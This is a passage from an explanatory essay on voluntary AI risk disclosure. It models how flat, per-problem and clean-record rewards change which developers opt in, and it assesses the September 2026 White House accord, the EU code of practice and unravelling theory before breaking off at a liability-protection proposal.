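# Rewards for Voluntary AI Risk Disclosure and Which Developers Opt In

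## How the form of a reward decides who joins

In voluntary AI risk disclosure, a government invites AI developers to report the dangers they find in their own products but does not require them to. In voluntary certification, which is closely related, a developer opens its systems or its management to a certifier, which checks them against a standard and issues a certificate. Both already exist. In October 2026 the British Standards Institution launched an assessment of AI risk management for products that the law does not require to have an outside check. Companies that pass get a certificate, a technical report and a trust mark, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 lets developers submit their most capable models for government testing before release and rules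 out any mandatory approval, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

Little reporting is compulsory. Laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models to report "critical safety incidents", but three of the four categories require actual harm, as LawAI, a legal research institute, points out in a 2026 commentary. A government that wants to hear about a danger before it hurts anyone therefore depends largely on developers to report it voluntarily.

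Disclosing risks has drawbacks for developers, so governments usually offer a reward for it. A flat reward is a fixed benefit for joining, regardless of what the developer later discloses or inspectors find. Prestige can be a flat reward. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body to test frontier models, with voluntary participation at first. He expected laboratories to join partly because being tested would show that they matter, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

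A case-dependent reward is one whose value depends on what a developer discloses, what inspectors find or what harm someone suffers, such as a payment for each problem reported or a bonus for a clean record. *The Perverse Effect of Corporate Leniency Programs* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) describes one offered to companies in general: since May 2025, the US Department of Justice has told them they can escape prosecution if they disclose their own misconduct, cooperate and put things right. That promise is worth a great deal to a company that fears an indictment but nothing to one with no misconduct to disclose. Liability protection, which gives developers that disclose or hold a certificate a legal advantage in lawsuits over harm, is also case-dependent because its value depends on whether anyone sues.

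### What a regulator cannot see

Developers differ in how risky their systems are, and each knows more about its own risk than any outsider does. Economists call this privately known risk the developer's type. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) models AI regulation this way, with a regulator who designs the rules and model providers who know their own types.

A developer's type stays hidden for several reasons. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a regulator cannot observe the data that went into a model. Developers could publish more, but many relevant details are legitimately confidential or need an expert to interpret them, which is why *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for outside auditors with secure access to non-public information. Developers also control how evidence about risk is produced. In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier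 AI Development*, Ezell and Bucknall draw on the history of tobacco, pharmaceuticals and chemicals to warn that AI firms may have incentives to conceal or distort such evidence, or to prevent anyone from producing it. Victims do not always report incidents either. When AI models broke into outside computer systems during tests in the summer of 2026, some of the organisations never noticed, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*.

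A regulator also cannot see hidden action, which is conduct it has no way to observe, such as how much care a developer takes after joining a scheme. In *The Economics of Agency*, Arrow (1984) distinguished hidden action from hidden information and gave the example of a car collision, where everybody can see the damage but hardly anybody can see how carefully the driver was driving. Hidden action is also called moral hazard, a term from insurance. Fire insurance, for example, makes owners less careful and even gives them a motive for arson.

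An AI regulator faces both problems at once, as does the regulator in a model that the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole published in 1986. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014) explains that the regulator in the model sees what a firm spent on production, but not how efficient the firm inherently is or how hard its manager tried to cut costs. Similarly, an outsider looking at an AI incident cannot easily tell an unusually dangerous line of development from ordinary carelessness.

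Hidden type leads to adverse selection, in which an offer open to all attracts mostly those whom the offerer least wants. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains this with used cars. Sellers know whether their car is a bad one (a "lemon") and buyers do not, so good and bad cars must sell at the same price, and the owners of good cars may prefer to keep them at that price. *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure* (Autor, 2004), a set of lecture notes, gives an example in which a good car is worth $2,000 to a buyer and $1,600 to its owner, while a lemon is worth $1,000 to a buyer and $800 to its owner. If half of all cars are lemons, a buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most $1,500. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so only lemons change hands, even though buyers value good cars more than their owners do. If 40 percent of cars or fewer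 are lemons, the good cars stay on the market.

Insurance is closer to the case of AI because the hidden quality in insurance is risk. Akerlof argued that Americans over 65 had trouble buying medical insurance, even though insurers could have charged them more, because a higher premium drives away the healthiest applicants first. The average risk among those who remain then rises, and there may be no premium that covers the cost. In a 1956 survey, 63 percent of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, compared with 31 percent of those over 65.

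*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* draws on Akerlof to argue that AI safety work earns too little when outsiders cannot verify it. Akerlof also listed institutions that reduce the problem, including guarantees, brand names and professional licences, and a safety certificate is an institution of the same kind.

Safe developers might come forward without a reward. If proof of quality is free, the sellers with the best products provide it. Buyers then think less of those who stay silent, so the next-best sellers provide it too, and this continues until buyers take silence as a sign of low quality. Autor calls this the full-disclosure principle, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) cites the same "unravelling" argument as a reason to give AI agents better ways to prove private information.

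But proof usually costs money. In Autor's example, paintings are worth up to $100,000 to their owners, buyers value each one 50% more than its owner does, and an appraisal costs $5,000. Owners whose paintings are worth less than $10,000 to them don't get an appraisal, so those who stay silent are at the bottom of the range. Even if market pressure works on AI developers exactly as in the theory, it will get the safe ones to disclose and miss those with the most to hide. Whether that is a failure depends on what the government wanted the disclosures for.

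### Two purposes that need different participants

One purpose of a scheme is to recognise safe developers, so that customers, insurers and regulators can treat them differently. Another is to learn about dangers, so that somebody can fix them and warn other developers whose systems may have the same flaw. A mix of participants that suits one purpose is bad for the other, though people often speak of the two as if they went together.

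In a hypothetical group of 100 developers, 80 are safe and 20 are risky. An inspection has a 5 percent chance of finding a serious problem at a safe developer and a 40 percent chance at a risky one. Inspecting all 100 would turn up 12 problems on average, 4 among the safe developers and 8 among the risky ones.

If only safe developers join, membership is informative. A customer who picks a member faces a 5 percent risk, compared with 12 percent for a customer who picks a developer at random. But inspectors find only 4 of the 12 problems, because the other 8 are at developers that did not join. The regulator can perhaps guess from their absence that these developers are risky, but it does not learn what is wrong with their systems.

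If only risky developers join, the inspectors find 8 problems with a fifth of the work required when everyone joins. Membership then signals that a developer is risky, so no developer would advertise it. If everyone joins, the inspectors find 12 problems, but membership doesn't distinguish safe developers from risky ones. Even if only developers with a clean inspection received a certificate, 12 risky developers would get one along with 76 safe ones, because a single inspection misses so many problems.

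Whether selection is "adverse" depends on the purpose. An insurer wants to avoid high-risk applicants, but a regulator looking for dangers wants high-risk developers to join most of all.

Incident reporting is meant to help people learn from incidents, and the lack of rewards for it looks like a weakness. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) examined two databases of AI incidents, found that both rely on voluntary reports and offer no incentive to file one, and inferred that under-reporting is likely. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that voluntary reporting systems may work better for risks that reporters themselves want reported, or when combined with safe harbours (protection from penalties for those who report) or other incentives. Neither document establishes which incentive would attract the developers with the most to report.

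### A model of the decision to join

A small model shows how the form of the reward matters. Joining a scheme costs a developer c in staff time, access for inspectors and delay. The inspectors find a problem with probability p, which is the developer's type and is low for safe developers and high for risky ones. A discovered problem costs the developer L in fines, lawsuits, lost customers and so on. The outside option, which is what a developer gains or loses by staying out, is zero in the base model. Without a reward, a participant therefore expects to lose c + pL, so nobody joins.

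Much of the evidence for taking L seriously comes from outside AI. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) reports that many firms test their own compliance with environmental law, but commentators think too few do, because firms fear that regulators will use the findings against them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports a similar pattern in cyber insurance, where firms bury the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence, and says there is no reason why AI should be immune. In a model of environmental accidents by a researcher named Sun, described by the business school ESMT Berlin, even a firm that is not at fault for a broken machine gains by staying quiet, because each day of silence delays the penalty.

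The joining threshold is the smallest reward at which a developer of a given type accepts the offer. A one-line derivation gives the threshold for each form of reward.

- With a flat reward F, a participant expects F − c − pL. This is at least zero when F ≥ c + pL.
- With a payment R for each problem, the developer collects R with probability p and expects pR − c − pL. Dividing by p gives R ≥ L + c/p.
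- With a bonus B for a clean record, the developer collects B with probability 1 − p and expects (1 − p)B − c − pL. The condition is B ≥ (c + pL)/(1 − p).

The thresholds for the flat reward and the clean-record bonus rise with p. A riskier developer expects to lose more by joining, so it needs a larger reward, and it also collects the clean-record bonus less often. The threshold for a payment per problem falls with p because a developer pays the joining cost c once, whatever happens. A developer with a 5 percent chance of a problem collects in one inspection out of 20, so each payment has to cover L plus 20 times the joining cost. At 40 percent, each payment has to cover L plus only two and a half times the joining cost.

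In this example, c is $1 million, L is $10 million, and p is 0.05 for safe developers and 0.40 for risky ones.

| Form of reward | Joining threshold | Safe developer | Risky developer | Who joins between the two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat reward | c + pL | 1.5 | 5 | Only safe |
| Payment per problem | L + c/p | 30 | 12.5 | Only risky |
| Clean-record bonus | (c + pL)/(1 − p) | about 1.58 | about 8.33 | Only safe |

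A flat reward from 1.5 up to 5 attracts only safe developers, and one of 5 or more attracts both safe and risky developers. A per-problem payment from 12.5 up to 30 attracts only risky developers. A clean-record bonus from about 1.58 up to 8.33 attracts only safe developers.

A larger reward therefore does not necessarily attract more of the developers a regulator wants. Doubling a flat reward from 2 to 4 adds no risky developers and only pays the safe ones more. The clean-record bonus has the widest range in which only safe developers join, which is useful to a regulator that wants to recognise them but knows c and L only roughly.

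Costs also differ a lot. With 80 safe and 20 risky developers, a flat reward of 5 brings in everyone, costs 500 and reveals 12 problems in expectation, or about 42 per problem. Of that 500, 280 goes to safe developers beyond what they needed to join. A payment of 12.5 per problem brings in only the 20 risky developers, and is expected to cost 100 and reveal 8 problems. The flat reward therefore costs 400 more and reveals 4 more problems, or 100 for each additional problem. That is far too much for a minor flaw, but may well be a good price for finding one that could cause a disaster. The model doesn't specify which kind the safe developers have.

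A payment of 30 per problem would also bring in all 100 developers and reveal all 12 problems, for a total of 360, which is less than the flat reward would cost.

Research on workers and donors supports the general idea that the form of an incentive affects who opts in. *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts* (2026), an experiment on pay, finds adverse selection into fixed wages and estimates that only 49 percent of workers would hold fixed-wage positions in a competitive market, fewer than would be efficient. *Rebate versus Matching, Again* (2026), a theoretical paper on subsidies for charitable giving, predicts that if donors enjoy the act of giving, more of them will opt into a rebate than into a matching scheme that changes the price of a donation by the same amount. It also predicts that those who opt in will tend to be the ones who respond most strongly. Neither paper shows how large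 the effect would be among a handful of AI companies.

### When a problem becomes profitable

A payment per problem has a serious defect, even though it seems to suit a regulator that wants to learn about dangers. To attract a developer by itself, the payment must reach the threshold L + c/p. Since c/p is greater than zero, such a payment exceeds L, so the participant is better off each time the inspectors find a problem.

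At a payment of 12.5, a risky developer gains 2.5 on every problem. With p = 0.40, its expected gain is 1, which just covers its joining cost. If it could cut p to 0.20 for free, its expected gain would fall to 0.5 and it would lose 0.5 overall, so the scheme gives it a reason not to make the improvement. Real developers have other reasons to prevent problems, such as their customers, their conscience and the harm an undetected flaw might do to them later, so the payment weakens their overall motive but may not eliminate it.

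Paying developers for each problem they disclose ties the payment to an outcome that becomes less likely when they take care. Economists usually do the reverse. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) sets out the standard approach, in which the party that pays cannot see effort, so it ties the payment to outcomes that effort makes more likely.

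The same conflict arises with other forms of reward. Suppose a scheme pays an amount a if the inspectors find a problem and an amount b if they do not. A participant's expected payoff is p(a − L) + (1 − p)b − c, which changes with p at the rate a − b − L. If that rate is negative, joining appeals more to safe developers, and participants profit from preventing problems. If it is positive, the reverse holds, and participants profit from having problems. A scheme that attracts only risky developers must have a positive rate, whatever amounts it pays, so in this model no scheme can attract them alone without weakening the motive to prevent problems.

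A regulator willing to let safe developers in too can fix the defect by adding a flat amount F to the payment r for each problem. A developer then joins if F ≥ c + p(L − r). If r = 10 and F = 1, the payment for each problem exactly offsets the loss from it and the flat amount covers the joining cost, so every developer joins. The regulator pays a total of 220 for all 12 problems, less than half the cost of the flat reward of 5. However, participants are then indifferent to problems. To leave them some motive for care, the regulator can set r = 8 and F = 1.8. Every developer still joins, each problem costs a participant 2, and the total is 276.

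A regulator that insists on having only risky developers can nearly eliminate the gain from each problem. A flat payment of 0.9 plus 10.25 per problem attracts only those developers and cuts the gain from 2.5 to 0.25, at the same total cost of 100. But safe developers stay out by a margin of less than 0.1, so a small error in estimating their costs would let them in.

Payments per problem still have the advantage of encouraging developers to look for problems. The model treats p as a fixed property of the developer, but in practice the number of problems found depends on how hard someone looks. Pfaff and Sanchirico therefore separate the incentive to test for violations from the incentive to comply, and propose making fines depend on how much effort the firm put into investigating. A clean-record bonus discourages developers from looking, so it is only safe to use where someone independent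 does the inspecting.

### What the model takes for granted

The base model includes only one reward at a time. A regulator could instead offer a menu of regulatory packages, designed so that each type of developer prefers the one meant for it. *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2014* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2014) credits Laffont and Tirole with this idea in the regulation of monopolies. Developers in the model care only about average gains and losses, and they trust the regulator to deliver the promised reward.

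An outside option of zero means that a developer that stays out never suffers for its problems. Suppose instead that half of those problems would come to light anyway, with the same loss L. Staying out now carries an expected loss, which is larger for risky developers. Their threshold for a flat reward falls from 5 to 3, while that of safe developers falls only from 1.5 to 1.25. Risky developers' threshold for a payment per problem falls from 12.5 to 7.5, which is less than L, so problems are no longer profitable. A payment of 7.5 still weakens the motive to prevent problems, because a participant loses 2.5 when it has one, while a developer outside the scheme expects to lose 5.

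A stronger assumption is that developers differ only in risk. Joining costs surely vary with size. The Decoder remarks that compulsory reviews before release would favour large, well-funded companies, and a voluntary scheme with the same paperwork would tend to as well. A safe start-up for which joining costs 5 instead of 1 needs a flat reward of 5.5, more than a risky developer with the usual costs. Losses also vary. A safe company with a famous name might lose 100 from a public finding and would then need a reward of 6. A flat reward of 5 would therefore attract the risky developer but neither safe one. The prediction that flat rewards favour safe developers holds only if differences in cost and reputation do not outweigh differences in risk, and I know of no general reason to assume this.

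The argument depends most on the assumption that developers know their own type. This is doubtful even in environmental regulation. The report version of *Environmental Self-Auditing* notes that the rules are so numerous and technical that a firm may struggle to know whether it complies. An AI developer has to judge systems whose behaviour may surprise the people who built them. It therefore decides whether to join based on the risk it believes it runs, and the true risk affects only what the inspectors find.

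Suppose 10 of the 20 risky developers sincerely believe that they are safe. A flat reward of 1.5 now attracts them along with the 80 safe ones, and inspectors can expect to find 8 problems instead of 4. This helps a regulator looking for dangers but hurts customers who took membership as a sign of safety. A payment of 12.5 per problem attracts only the 10 developers that know they are risky, so inspections reveal 4 problems instead of 8. If no developer knew its own type, all of them would estimate their risk at the average of 12 percent. A flat reward of 2.2 would then attract all 100, and anything less would attract none.

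## Public pledges with little reward: the White House accord and the EU code of practice

A public pledge costs a government almost nothing. The companies that sign get publicity and some official goodwill, which counts as a small flat reward in the model. In September 2026, six American companies signed such a pledge at the White House. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers offers somewhat more, because signing helps a company show that it obeys a law.

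### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The executives signed for Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Later White House statements list Elon Musk's company as SpaceX instead of xAI. The draft came from the industry. According to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta discussed the idea with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and texted other executives before the meeting.

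The accord sets out four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls, with which a company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release. They should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that someone fixes the faults.
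3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same things from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the internal team and the auditor and oversees the repairs.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it imposes no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge of compliance and creates no government certification. Business Standard adds that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Auditors report to the company's board, and the company doesn't have to publish their findings.

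The wording is also loose. A former official of the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks notes in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. They use "will" only for meeting regularly about standards. Luiza Jarovsky, an AI governance specialist cited in Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, objects that nobody defined "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or proposed a way to measure them.

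Several people who came to the meeting did not sign. Hindustan Times lists Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir, but gives no reasons.

The government has since made the pledge more specific. Its AI task force adopted a charter in October, according to Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026), and met the six companies on 3 December to agree on dates. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment on board committees is weaker. The companies "will aim to" have them meet by the end of January, according to a White House statement quoted in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on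 Thursday*. The commitments remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

The new dates matter because they make broken promises easier to identify. Anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor, but it is hard to show that a company has broken a promise about what it "should" do.

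### The EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes in detail how to meet binding duties under the AI Act. The Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks, such as a large language model) to document the model and have a policy for respecting copyright. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which covers only the most capable models.

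A company that doesn't sign the code still has to obey the Act, but it can't rely on the code as a convenient way to show compliance. It has to use other adequate means, and the Commission has told non-signatories to expect more requests for information. The Act also requires the Commission to take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, which can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

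The two parts of the reward attract different developers. Simpler paperwork is worth the same to every developer that signs, but a lower fine helps only those that get fined, so it is worth more to risky developers. If signing cut a fine from 100 to 80, the reduction would be worth 1 to a developer with a 5 percent chance of being fined and 8 to one with a 40 percent chance. But the safety chapter also generally calls for outside evaluation of the most capable models, which risky developers have more reason to dislike.

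About two dozen companies had signed the code by August 2025, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and the French developer Mistral. Many of the others were small firms with no model capable enough for the safety chapter to apply. Meta refused to sign, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, complaining that other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright rules overreached. Google signed but warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe.

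The Commission promised that for the first year it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, so the code's legal advantages have only recently had financial value. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

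### Who signs which pledge

The White House had collected pledges before, in July 2023, when seven companies promised the Biden administration that they would test their models before release, protect them from theft and share information about risks. Nine more had joined by the following summer. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, finds that the two White House agreements share the same central idea. Together with the EU code, they allow a rough comparison of what the same companies did under different terms.

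| Company | White House commitments, 2023–24 | EU code, August 2025 | White House accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Microsoft, Amazon | Signed | Signed | Attended, did not sign |
| Meta | Signed | Refused | Signed |
| xAI | Did not sign | Signed the safety chapter only | Signed |

The table shows that Meta signed the accord and refused the code, while Microsoft signed the code but not the accord. This doesn't fit a model in which developers differ only in how risky they are and each scheme offers a flat reward. In that model, the safest developers join first and a more generous scheme adds riskier ones, so no company joins a scheme that a safer one refused. Yet whichever of Meta and Microsoft is riskier joined a scheme that the other stayed out of.

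Differences in risk cannot fully explain who signed, so the list of signatories should not be read as a ranking of safety. The companies that refused to sign the code cited concerns about copyright, legal certainty and innovation, and Meta's chief executive had helped to write the accord. Perhaps nobody pressed Microsoft or Amazon to sign in 2026.

### When silence counts as bad news

A pledge without a reward could still work if people took a refusal to sign as a sign that the developer had something to hide. The previous section covered this unravelling argument, which Grossman set out in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News* (1981).

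Four firms sell products of quality 1, 2, 3 and 4, and buyers value each product at its quality. Each firm knows its own quality and can prove it for free. At first none of them discloses it, so buyers pay the average, 2.5.

The firm with quality 4 gains 1.5 by proving it. Buyers then know that a silent firm has quality 1, 2 or 3, so they pay 2. The firm with quality 3 is now better off proving its quality too, which leaves only firms 1 and 2 silent and lowers the price to 1.5. The firm with quality 2 then does the same. Only the firm with quality 1 stays silent, so buyers can work out its quality.

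No government has paid for any of this. The worst firm loses as much by staying silent as by disclosing, so in theory a regulator learns the quality of all four firms. If the argument held for AI, inviting developers to be audited would be enough, and a reward would waste money.

It depends on several conditions, though. Buyers must be able to check what firms claim. If they cannot, the firm with quality 1 will claim quality 4, and buyers will have no reason to believe any firm. Disclosure must also be cheap, as the example of the paintings showed. If proof costs 0.6, the firm with quality 2 stays silent because it would gain only 0.5 by disclosing, and if proof costs 2, no firm discloses.

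Full disclosure also requires buyers to be sceptical of silence. Suppose proof is free, but 60 percent of buyers don't think about why a firm is silent and still value it at 2.5. Once the firms with quality 3 and 4 have disclosed, the other buyers value a silent firm at 1.5, so the average valuation is 2.1. The firm with quality 2 therefore does better by staying silent, and so does the firm with quality 1, which is valued at more than twice its worth.

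These obstacles reinforce each other. If disclosure costs 0.8 and all buyers are sceptical, the firm with quality 3 discloses, because it gets 2.2 after costs and would get only 2 by staying silent. If the cost is the same but 60 percent of buyers are unsceptical, that firm would get 2.3 by staying silent, so only the best firm discloses.

Another condition is that the audience must be sure the firm has something to disclose. Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) examines the case where investors cannot tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news. Suppose each of the four firms has a 50 percent chance of having tested its product. Untested firms are all silent, and their average quality is 2.5. If tested firms of quality 1 and 2 are silent too, the average quality of a silent firm is about 2.17, so the firm with quality 2 does better by hiding its result.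 This may be the condition that fails most often for AI, because outsiders seldom know which tests a developer ran. This uncertainty also gives developers a reason to skip some tests, or at least not to reveal that they ran them.

### Do audiences draw the right conclusion?

Economists can create nearly ideal conditions for unravelling in a laboratory. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Jin, Luca and Martin had people play a game in pairs, each with a sender and a receiver. The sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to the receiver or say nothing. Senders could not lie, and showing the number was free. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more the closer their guess was to the number, and senders earned more the higher the guess.

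Senders showed high numbers and often withheld low ones, although theory predicts that they will show every number except 1, for which it makes no difference. They were right to withhold low numbers, because receivers on average guessed too high when a sender said nothing. On average, senders correctly anticipated these guesses. Receivers became more sceptical only when the experimenters told them the true number after each of dozens of rounds.

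*Theories and Tests of "Blind Bidding" in Sealed-Bid Auctions* (Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey, 1989) reports a similar result from an earlier experiment. Over repeated auctions, bidders learned to treat undescribed goods as poor ones, and sellers moved toward full disclosure. People have few chances to learn this way in AI, because there are only a few frontier developers, serious accidents have been rare so far, and someone who trusts a silent company may not find out for years whether that was wise.

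*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on users of AI in particular. Participants made a series of decisions, such as whether a hotel review was fake. In each of ten rounds, they could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems, some of which were low-quality "lemons". Each system had two hidden qualities, its accuracy and the quality of its data, which determined how well it coped with new cases. The experimenters varied the share of lemons (low, medium or high) and whether participants saw nothing about the systems or only their accuracy. Another group faced many lemons and saw both scores.

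When participants had no information about the systems, they reacted too little to the share of lemons. They delegated too little when most systems were good and too much when most were bad, and they learned only a little over the ten rounds.

Showing participants the accuracy scores improved results enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons, although it helped less where lemons were most common. Participants delegated about as often as before but chose better systems. Those with full information, who saw both scores, avoided the lemons but still delegated only about 58 percent of decisions to systems that were right 90 percent of the time. They lost around 20 percent compared with delegating every decision.

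The experiment bears on whether a seller loses anything by staying silent, though it doesn't test unravelling itself, since the experimenters decided what to reveal and no seller chose silence. If users rely on opaque systems even when many of them are bad, the seller of a bad one has little to fear from saying nothing. The accuracy scores also suggest that a regulator could achieve a lot by requiring every developer to publish a few simple facts.

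Voluntary food labelling shows a similar gap outside the laboratory. Erlei and colleagues cite research in which makers of healthier products disclosed and makers of unhealthy ones often did not. But not all buyers of AI are ordinary consumers. A bank or a hospital can employ someone to ask why a supplier has no audit, and a regulator can treat every refusal to disclose as a warning. The evidence on unsceptical audiences therefore applies less to them.

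In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies that made the 2023 commitments on how much they had publicly shown they were doing to meet them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over 50 percent. On the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

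The scoring system gave no credit for silence, just as the theory's sceptical audience would give none, but most companies still said nothing. Some may have had good security and kept quiet because describing it would help thieves. In that case, the theory's assumption that disclosure does a company little harm would not hold. Even so, outsiders cannot tell careful companies from careless ones on a commitment that all of them signed.

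### When rivals distrust a warning

In the unravelling argument, people are suspicious of silence. But an AI company's competitors may have reason to distrust its warnings instead, because the company gains on them if it persuades them to slow down.

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 paper, models two laboratories that each have a private system for detecting danger. Each decides whether to begin a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. Because the laboratories fear losing their place in the race, they set too high a threshold of risk for acting, so even a compelling warning produces no joint response. A laboratory can make things worse by selectively disclosing evidence to make a danger look graver, because its rival then trusts the shared evidence less. Warnings are most credible when the rival is already close to being able to verify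 the danger itself.

This result is theoretical, and the size of the problem among real laboratories is unknown. But it shows that competitors need a way to check the evidence, and neither goodwill nor a bigger reward for disclosure would give them one. An auditor trusted by both sides perhaps could, but under the accord each company picks its own auditor, who reports to that company's board.

### What a signature reveals

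Signing a pledge can distinguish safe developers from risky ones only if it costs the risky ones noticeably more. In the previous section's model, the flat reward needed for a developer to join was c + pL, the joining cost plus the expected loss from a discovered problem. This was $1.5 million for a safe developer and $5 million for a risky one.

The accord probably makes both costs much smaller. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical blog post, argues that every signatory that develops frontier models already has safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight, so c is close to zero. L is also smaller, because a company that chooses its own auditor and keeps the report private loses few customers over a bad one. If c is $100,000 and L is $1 million, the thresholds fall to $150,000 and $500,000. For a large company, favourable coverage of an afternoon with the president might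 well be worth more than either.

Everyone then signs, so the list of signatories doesn't help identify risky developers. Even if half of the 20 risky developers in the earlier group of 100 didn't sign, a signatory's chance of being risky would fall only from 20 percent to 11 percent.

The accord can still be useful, because companies' later actions may be more informative than their signatures. Choosing a demanding auditor and publishing the findings would hurt a risky developer more than a safe one. A company could do both now without anyone's permission, and the unravelling argument implies that the safest one should want to. If none has done so after the audits, the most likely explanations are that publishing is itself burdensome or that the companies expect nobody to hold silence against them.

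### Pledges that turn into law

Defenders of such pledges see them as a first step. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) argues that a voluntary text can keep up with fast-changing technology, and that audits may catch faulty procedures before anyone is harmed. It adds that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, might punish a company that breaks a public promise, and that courts might come to treat the accord as the standard for any careful developer, including those that never signed.

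The accord's signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn the measures into law over time, and Zuckerberg called the accord "a start". The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports that internal controls and outside audits both appear in state and federal draft rules. Companies that have worked with auditors for a year will know more about what an audit can achieve, and lawmakers can learn from them.

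But enforcement through the FTC requires a promise specific enough to break, and the September text contains few. The December deadlines give the agency more to enforce. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice-chair of the task force that negotiated them, which could make him either better informed about breaches or more reluctant to embarrass his partners. The Cato Institute itself notes that nobody has said who decides whether controls are "robust", what sanctions a company faces, or whether a good audit protects it from legal action.

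The historical record only partly supports the defenders. The 2023 commitments led to a binding executive order by President Biden, but Trump revoked it. Ben Buchanan, who helped write those commitments, told Sanger that the administration had known in 2023 that "voluntary pledges alone would not be enough". In Europe, the law came first and the code filled in the details, so the legal duties remain even if signatories change their minds.

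The expectation of a law also affects who signs a pledge now. A company that helps write the pledge can hope that a later law will resemble its existing practices. AI Central considers this the real reward of the accord, because smaller developers and those that release their models openly would have to build the same structures from scratch. Its post offers no evidence of the companies' motives, but the incentive exists either way. The Cato Institute, which views the accord favorably, also worries that smaller firms have no say in rules that may later govern them. This kind of reward goes to companies for being large and early, and has little to do with their safety.

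A law that copied the accord would still not address how fast companies develop their models. In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), laboratories race for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. The accord does not slow this race, because each laboratory gains as much as before from speeding up. In an illustrative scenario with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, making every laboratory spend a quarter of its computing power on safety lowers the chance to about 54 percent, while a common limit on research speed lowers it to about 4 percent. Gan takes the starting figures from another group's worked example and does not present them as estimates of the real danger, so the gap between the two policies is more informative than either number. The audits could still reduce risk by making the companies take more care.

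## Liability protection for certified developers

Protection from lawsuits could be a much larger reward than publicity or official goodwill. A developer volunteers for checks by a private, government-approved certifier. If the developer passes, people harmed through its systems find it harder, or impossible, to win damages from it. The government pays very little for this, because the cost falls on injured people who would otherwise have been compensated.

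California and Connecticut passed laws in 2026 that grew out of this idea. Both give much weaker protection than the original proposal, and no developer can join either scheme yet.

### The original exchange

In the United States, a person whom someone else wrongfully injures can usually sue for damages under tort law. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes to exempt developers from part of that law if they accept outside oversight. The exchange has seven parts:

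1. A legislature creates a commission that licenses private certifiers. Its members include officials who know about AI and outsiders whom politicians appoint. Certifiers have to show that they are competent and independent of the industry.
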